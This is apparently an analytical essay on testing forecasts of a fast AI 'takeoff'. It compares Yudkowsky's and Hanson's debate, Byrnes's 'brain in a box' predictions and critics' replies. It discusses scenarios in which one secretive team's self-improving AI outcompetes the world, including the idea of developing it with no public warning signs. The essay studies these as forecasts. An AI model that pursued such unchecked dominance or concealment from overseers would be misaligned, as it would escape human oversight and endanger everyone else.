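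In his scenario, a team much like the AI projects of the day finds deep new insights and combines them with published ones. The team works in its basement until it has an AI that can reprogram itself. An "intelligence explosion" follows, in which each version of the AI designs a smarter one. Hanson restated the scenario as something very small becoming very big very quickly, so that "this thing in the basement is outcompeting the entire rest of the world". The scenario is unrelated to the philosophers' brain in a vat, whose experiences a computer supplies, and to proposals to confine a dangerous AI by cutting it off from the outside world.

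Yudkowsky also planned to make this happen. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of the two men's predictions, his institute was openly seeking money on its website in 2006 to build a self-improving AI.

### Six claims in one phrase

The phrase combines at least six claims. For each claim, the table gives an invented case in which it is true and the other five are false.

| Claim | A case in which only this claim is true |
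|---|---|
| A small team builds it | Ten people with a rented data centre make thousands of small improvements over twenty years, while rivals keep pace |
| It takes few insights | Two published ideas make AGI possible, and large companies spend a decade and billions of dollars putting them to use |
| It needs little computing power | After decades of small improvements by thousands of people, AGI runs on a home computer that anyone can buy |
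| It takes a short time | Several large companies add chips to their data centres, and all their AIs go from mediocre to superhuman in the same month |
| One group gets far ahead | A large company slowly pulls away from its rivals over thirty years because it owns most of the chips |
| The AI improves itself | Every large company's AI does its own research, and all of them improve at a similar, moderate pace |

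Yudkowsky separated two questions during the debate: whether software could learn far better than a brain, and whether one group would have such software to itself. Hanson accepted that machines could become vastly more capable than people and that the economy might then grow much faster. He expected this to happen across the whole world economy, with many groups sharing their improvements.

Yudkowsky also said that rapid takeoff "does go out the window" if no design could outperform the human brain, no machine could run faster than a brain, and nothing could produce knowledge faster than civilisation has. This condition is clear, but each part is a claim that something is impossible, and no number of failed projects could prove that.

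### Could anyone settle the motion?

The motion covered only one of the six claims. As Hanson recalled it, the motion was that, compared with farming and industry, "intelligence-explosion first movers will soon dominate a larger fraction of the future world". Audience members wrote down whether they agreed and were to vote again at the end. The votes could measure whether the debate persuaded people, but not whether the motion was true.

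The motion has a benchmark, unlike many claims about AGI, but the benchmark depends on who counts as a first mover. Hanson pointed out that Edinburgh gained something from being early to the Industrial Revolution without taking over the world, while northern Europe came closer to doing so. A single AI company could plausibly gain more than Edinburgh did and still fall far short of northern Europe. The motion also doesn't specify how soon "soon" is, or whether the fraction is of output, land or people. It has no deadline, because it applies only after an intelligence explosion has begun.

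Here is a version that statisticians could check, with invented numbers:

> Within ten years of the first year in which world output grows by 20%, one company or government will control more than half of the world's computing power.

A company that had spent a trillion dollars on data centres could make this true. Yudkowsky would then win the argument about centralisation even though nobody had built a brain in a box.

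### Past economies and human evolution

Hanson argued from three events that each made growth at least a hundred times faster. These were the arrival of whatever made humans special (perhaps language), the start of farming, and the start of industry. By his account, the first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. About half of farming's spread came from the original farmers taking over territory, and the rest from other people copying them and interbreeding with them. The pioneers of industry gained a more modest advantage, because they needed trading partners and other regions could copy them. Hanson thinks the first humans gained the most because other species could not learn from them, whereas later people could learn from each other. If AI developers can also copy one another, a single project should not get far ahead.

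He also doubted that a clever design could make up for a lack of accumulated knowledge. He compared a mind to New York, whose layout has many faults. Someone could build a better-planned city in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city depends mostly on many people doing many particular things. Similarly, an AI in a basement would start far behind a world full of projects that borrow from each other.

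Yudkowsky expected the next great change to resemble the rise of humans. Chimpanzee brains have nearly the same areas as human brains, and he argued that evolution had too little time to build much complex new machinery in the five million years since the two lines separated. Yet chimpanzees do no science, so a modest change in design apparently let humans produce in hours the sort of knowledge that had taken evolution millions of years. He guessed that AI needed about ten more major insights, and later said that "one or two" could be enough for a machine to pull ahead. Neither figure can be tested as it stands, because nobody has a way to count insights.

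One argument rests on three cases and the other on one. Both include the rise of humans, but the two men disagreed about how to explain it. Hanson thought humans had pulled ahead of chimpanzees because they could pass on culture, and that chimpanzees lacked social skills more than intelligence. If he is right, then to gain a similar advantage an AI would need a new way of accumulating knowledge that people with ordinary computers don't have. Yudkowsky replied that a machine might merely do the same sort of thing as a brain a million times faster, and so fit a year of thought into about 31 seconds. Hanson pointed out that other AI projects would have fast computers too.

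Hanson thought the scenario had a small chance of happening and wanted people to work on it. He also granted that whole brain emulation, his expected route to machine intelligence, could give the first successful group a sudden lead if computing was already cheap.

### Whose smaller predictions did better?

While arguing about the distant future, the two men also made predictions that could be tested sooner. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* collects these from the debate, their earlier blog posts and later summaries, about 700 pages in all from 2008 to 2013. It judges each prediction by whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

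| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will one project's improvements help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
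| Does progress depend more on algorithms or on computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power, along with accumulated knowledge | Hanson |

The reviewer concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, but acknowledges that the sample is small, that the result depends on how much each question counts, and that the review may have missed some predictions because parts of the book were only read quickly.

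Readers also disputed the scoring. Two commenters would have scored the question about sharing in Yudkowsky's favor. One observed that two language models can learn from each other's outputs but have no good way to exchange what is inside them. The other noted that companies mostly train new systems without reusing old ones.

The review leaves two further questions open. The first is whether an AI needs human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games, which favours Yudkowsky's view, but language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, which favours Hanson's. The second is whether progress comes from a few big insights or many small ones. The reviewer thinks recent progress looks more like what Hanson described, but doubts that either man had made a clear enough prediction.

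Yudkowsky had roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. AI then advanced mainly on ever larger machines, which would have surprised anyone who expected better algorithms to drive progress. But his estimate was about what is possible in principle, so progress on larger machines doesn't refute it.

Later events have strengthened the case for both men. As Yudkowsky expected, AI has advanced rapidly while researchers still lack an emulation of a fly. Hanson expected closely matched rivals, and that has also held up so far. By November 2026, for example, Google and Anthropic had nearly matched OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3. The main dispute remains unsettled because a future project could still get further ahead than any has so far.

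### Byrnes's numbers

In June 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defended a version of the scenario that contains more numbers than most. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that large language models (LLMs) will never become AGI and that a different kind of AI, which learns more like the brain, will go from obscurity to superintelligence very quickly.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He thinks most of its intelligence comes from the cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. The design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and it changed little after humans separated from chimpanzees. Yet people have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists and that nobody has found it yet.

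Useful ideas can remain undiscovered for a long time, and Byrnes gives wheels on suitcases as an example. The brain also shows that some physical system can learn as people do, but it is weaker evidence that the underlying principle is simple enough for a small team to find and use.

Byrnes's test for AGI is whether AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue, with no human intervention. This is easy to observe, although a forecaster would have to decide who may supply the starting money and sign the legal documents. Few people could pass alone, but Byrnes lets a group of AIs try, as groups of people do. The table lists his main predictions.

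| Prediction | What would count against it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs will never become AGI | An LLM-based system builds the billion-dollar company unaided | No AI appears to have done this, but LLMs have become much better at research and at learning new tasks |
| Training an AGI from scratch will take about one gaming graphics card | The new kind of AI reaches human level only in large data centres, and years of work don't change that | None, since nobody has built one |
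| Going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and 0 to 2 years | The new kind of AI does impressive work that LLMs can't, then stays below superhuman level for years | None |
| The jump will not need self-improvement | Progress stalls near human level until AI takes over the research | None |

The prediction about LLMs is the only one that today's AI can test directly. Byrnes counts extra training, tools and surrounding software as part of an LLM, so it would be hard to defend the prediction by crediting a success to those additions. He expected LLMs to remain research aids, like search engines and programming libraries, and not to become autonomous researchers. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof casts doubt on that expectation, as does a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026 and was produced with the help of AI. Byrnes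 had cited the hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, to show that a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick solution.

The evidence on this point has shifted against Byrnes, although producing a proof is different from running a company, and Astra's weak result on AutomationBench suggests that current systems are still unreliable at office work. If the evidence shifts much further, LLMs may become AGI before his new kind of AI appears.

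Byrnes expects training to take a thousandth of the computing that went into LLMs in 2022. He cites an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, which would put training at 2 × 10²². He thinks researchers would use something like ten H100s, the chips in xAI's original Colossus cluster. At about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second each, ten chips running at full speed would finish in 23 days, which roughly fits the couple of weeks he predicts. A commenter estimates a human lifetime's worth of computation at 3 × 10²³ operations, fifteen times as much, which would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. A small team could afford even that, and Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to afford it.

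The 30 person-years could be fifteen people working for two years. The LLM-based scenario *AI 2027* has millions of person-years of research over the same range of ability. Byrnes's figure depends on the starting point. He counts from when the new AI does something that seems impressive and on the way to AGI, such as helping with AI research or opening up a large new market. He adds that this requires doing things LLMs can't.

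That last condition makes the prediction easier to fulfil as LLMs improve. The better LLMs are at research, the closer a new system already is to superintelligence when it surpasses them. The gap could therefore shrink to 30 person-years even if the new kind of AI develops as slowly as its critics expect. A forecaster could prevent this by measuring the gap from what LLMs could do in June 2025.

Byrnes differs from Yudkowsky mainly over self-improvement. He uses a rule of thumb from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

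> rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of making further progress

In many scenarios of rapid takeoff, progress speeds up because AIs that do research multiply the research effort. Byrnes instead expects progress to become much easier once someone finds the core of intelligence. If it became a hundred times easier, the same small team would progress a hundred times as fast. He accepts that the AI could then improve itself further, but thinks the critical part of the takeoff would be over before it could.

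### The case for slower progress

A commenter named Ryan gives the most detailed reply to Byrnes. He expects a weak, wasteful version of any new kind of AI to come before a good one, and researchers to combine it with LLMs. He therefore expects someone to automate big parts of AI research on a much larger cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also points out that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress, since someone could explain the core of a modern LLM in about 30 pages, but it took years of research to get there.

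Byrnes compares his future AI to AlphaZero, which learned board games from scratch, and says that getting such a system to a skilled human level takes a lot of work but making it superhuman takes little more. Ryan replies that computers took many years to pass through the human range in both chess and Go. He estimates that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from two standard deviations above the median player, a skilled level, to about 7.5 above. For future AIs around the level of top humans, he expects a gain of only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing. For a system that starts on one gaming card, this is the difference between needing a small cluster, at 300 times as much, and a large data centre.

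Another commenter argues that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain probably contains many separate innovations. If there were twenty, researchers might find a few, build a mediocre AGI, and then spend years on the rest. A third reader answers that even if inventors improved a machine gradually, as they did the steam engine, a copy of the finished version may do nothing until the last part is in place.

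Byrnes agrees that his AI may work badly before it works well, but he claims it won't do anything impressive until it is almost finished. He also doubts that copying human text would speed it up, because a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means, while an LLM learns to repeat it. He says a hybrid that did no better than existing LLMs would not have reached his starting line. This answer is consistent, but it shows that his prediction depends heavily on where that line is.

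In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) agrees with Byrnes that a new kind of AI could come soon, but expects it to arrive very differently. He estimates the date with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a certain time has an even chance of lasting that long again. Nine years had passed since the transformer, the design behind LLMs, so he gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine more. His figure for a 25% chance is three years. Both figures fit a simple formula for the chance that the wait is longer than t years:

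> chance of waiting longer than t years = 9 / (9 + t)

With t = 3 this is 75%, leaving a 25% chance that the advance has already come. The rule is crude. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given a 50% chance of another such advance within a year.

Alexander doesn't expect companies to bet on a new approach while LLMs keep improving with scale. If LLMs stop improving, he predicts a few months of confusion while the big laboratories try ideas they already have. Progress would then resume "wherever LLMs stop working, going at the same rate". On this view, the new kind of AI would start in a giant data centre rather than a basement.

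Byrnes had already argued in 2025 that a system that learns from scratch can't automatically inherit LLMs' level of ability. He also challenged believers in smooth progress to name a bottleneck that would let a new kind of AI look impressive but keep it from becoming superintelligent, even after hundreds of person-years of work. Ryan names computing efficiency, since the first version might need a thousand times as much computing as a brain. Alexander gives little reason why progress should continue at the same rate, and the history of one technology can't establish that it will. His prediction does have the advantage that outsiders could see whether it comes true.

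### When no warning is part of the prediction

In the 2011 debate, an audience member suggested that the team in the basement would have reasons to release partial results. Yudkowsky replied, "We were not planning to have any windows in the basement." Byrnes also expects little to be released early, even without secrecy, because a team that needs little computing has little need for early revenue, and its engineers can achieve more by improving the system than by selling it. He expects the new kind of AI to be unimpressive, little known and little used until at most two years before superintelligence, and it might never have a customer.

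Someone who believes this scenario and someone who considers it nonsense therefore both expect to see no warning signs in almost every year before the jump. By the standard that Armstrong and colleagues took from Popper, the scenario makes a testable prediction about its outcome but hardly any about the years before it. The absence of warning signs is not evidence for or against the scenario, since both of them expect it.

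A date would make the prediction easier to test. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a brain in a box will appear between 2030 and 2050, with every year equally likely, and a 50% chance that it never will. If none has appeared by the start of 2040, half of that period has passed, and the probability that one ever will falls to one in three. If none has appeared by the end of the period, the probability is zero. Byrnes gives a range of "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025 but adds that it could be sooner or later, so reaching any particular year without a brain in a box would not refute him.

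Researchers can also test some of the reasoning behind the scenario now. Byrnes points out that deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical sign language without having learned one, and predicts that an LLM trained without any grammatical language would not invent grammar. If the LLM did invent grammar, that would weaken one of his reasons for thinking that LLMs learn in the wrong way. If it didn't, that would support the difference he sees between LLMs and people, but not his figure of 30 person-years.

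The strongest evidence against Byrnes would be the kind of warning that his critics expect: a new type of AI that becomes useful, attracts investment and then improves in public for several years without becoming superintelligent. That suggests a conditional forecast, again with invented details:

> If an AI that is not based on an LLM becomes the first to do a job that the best LLMs of June 2025 could not do, and at least ten companies pay for it, then within two years an AI of the same kind will build a company with $1 billion in annual revenue, without human help.

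This prediction could turn out to be false, and everyone would know when its time period began. But it would be void if the new AI never had ten customers, which Byrnes considers most likely. At the low end of his range, the first impressive result and superintelligence would arrive within the same week.
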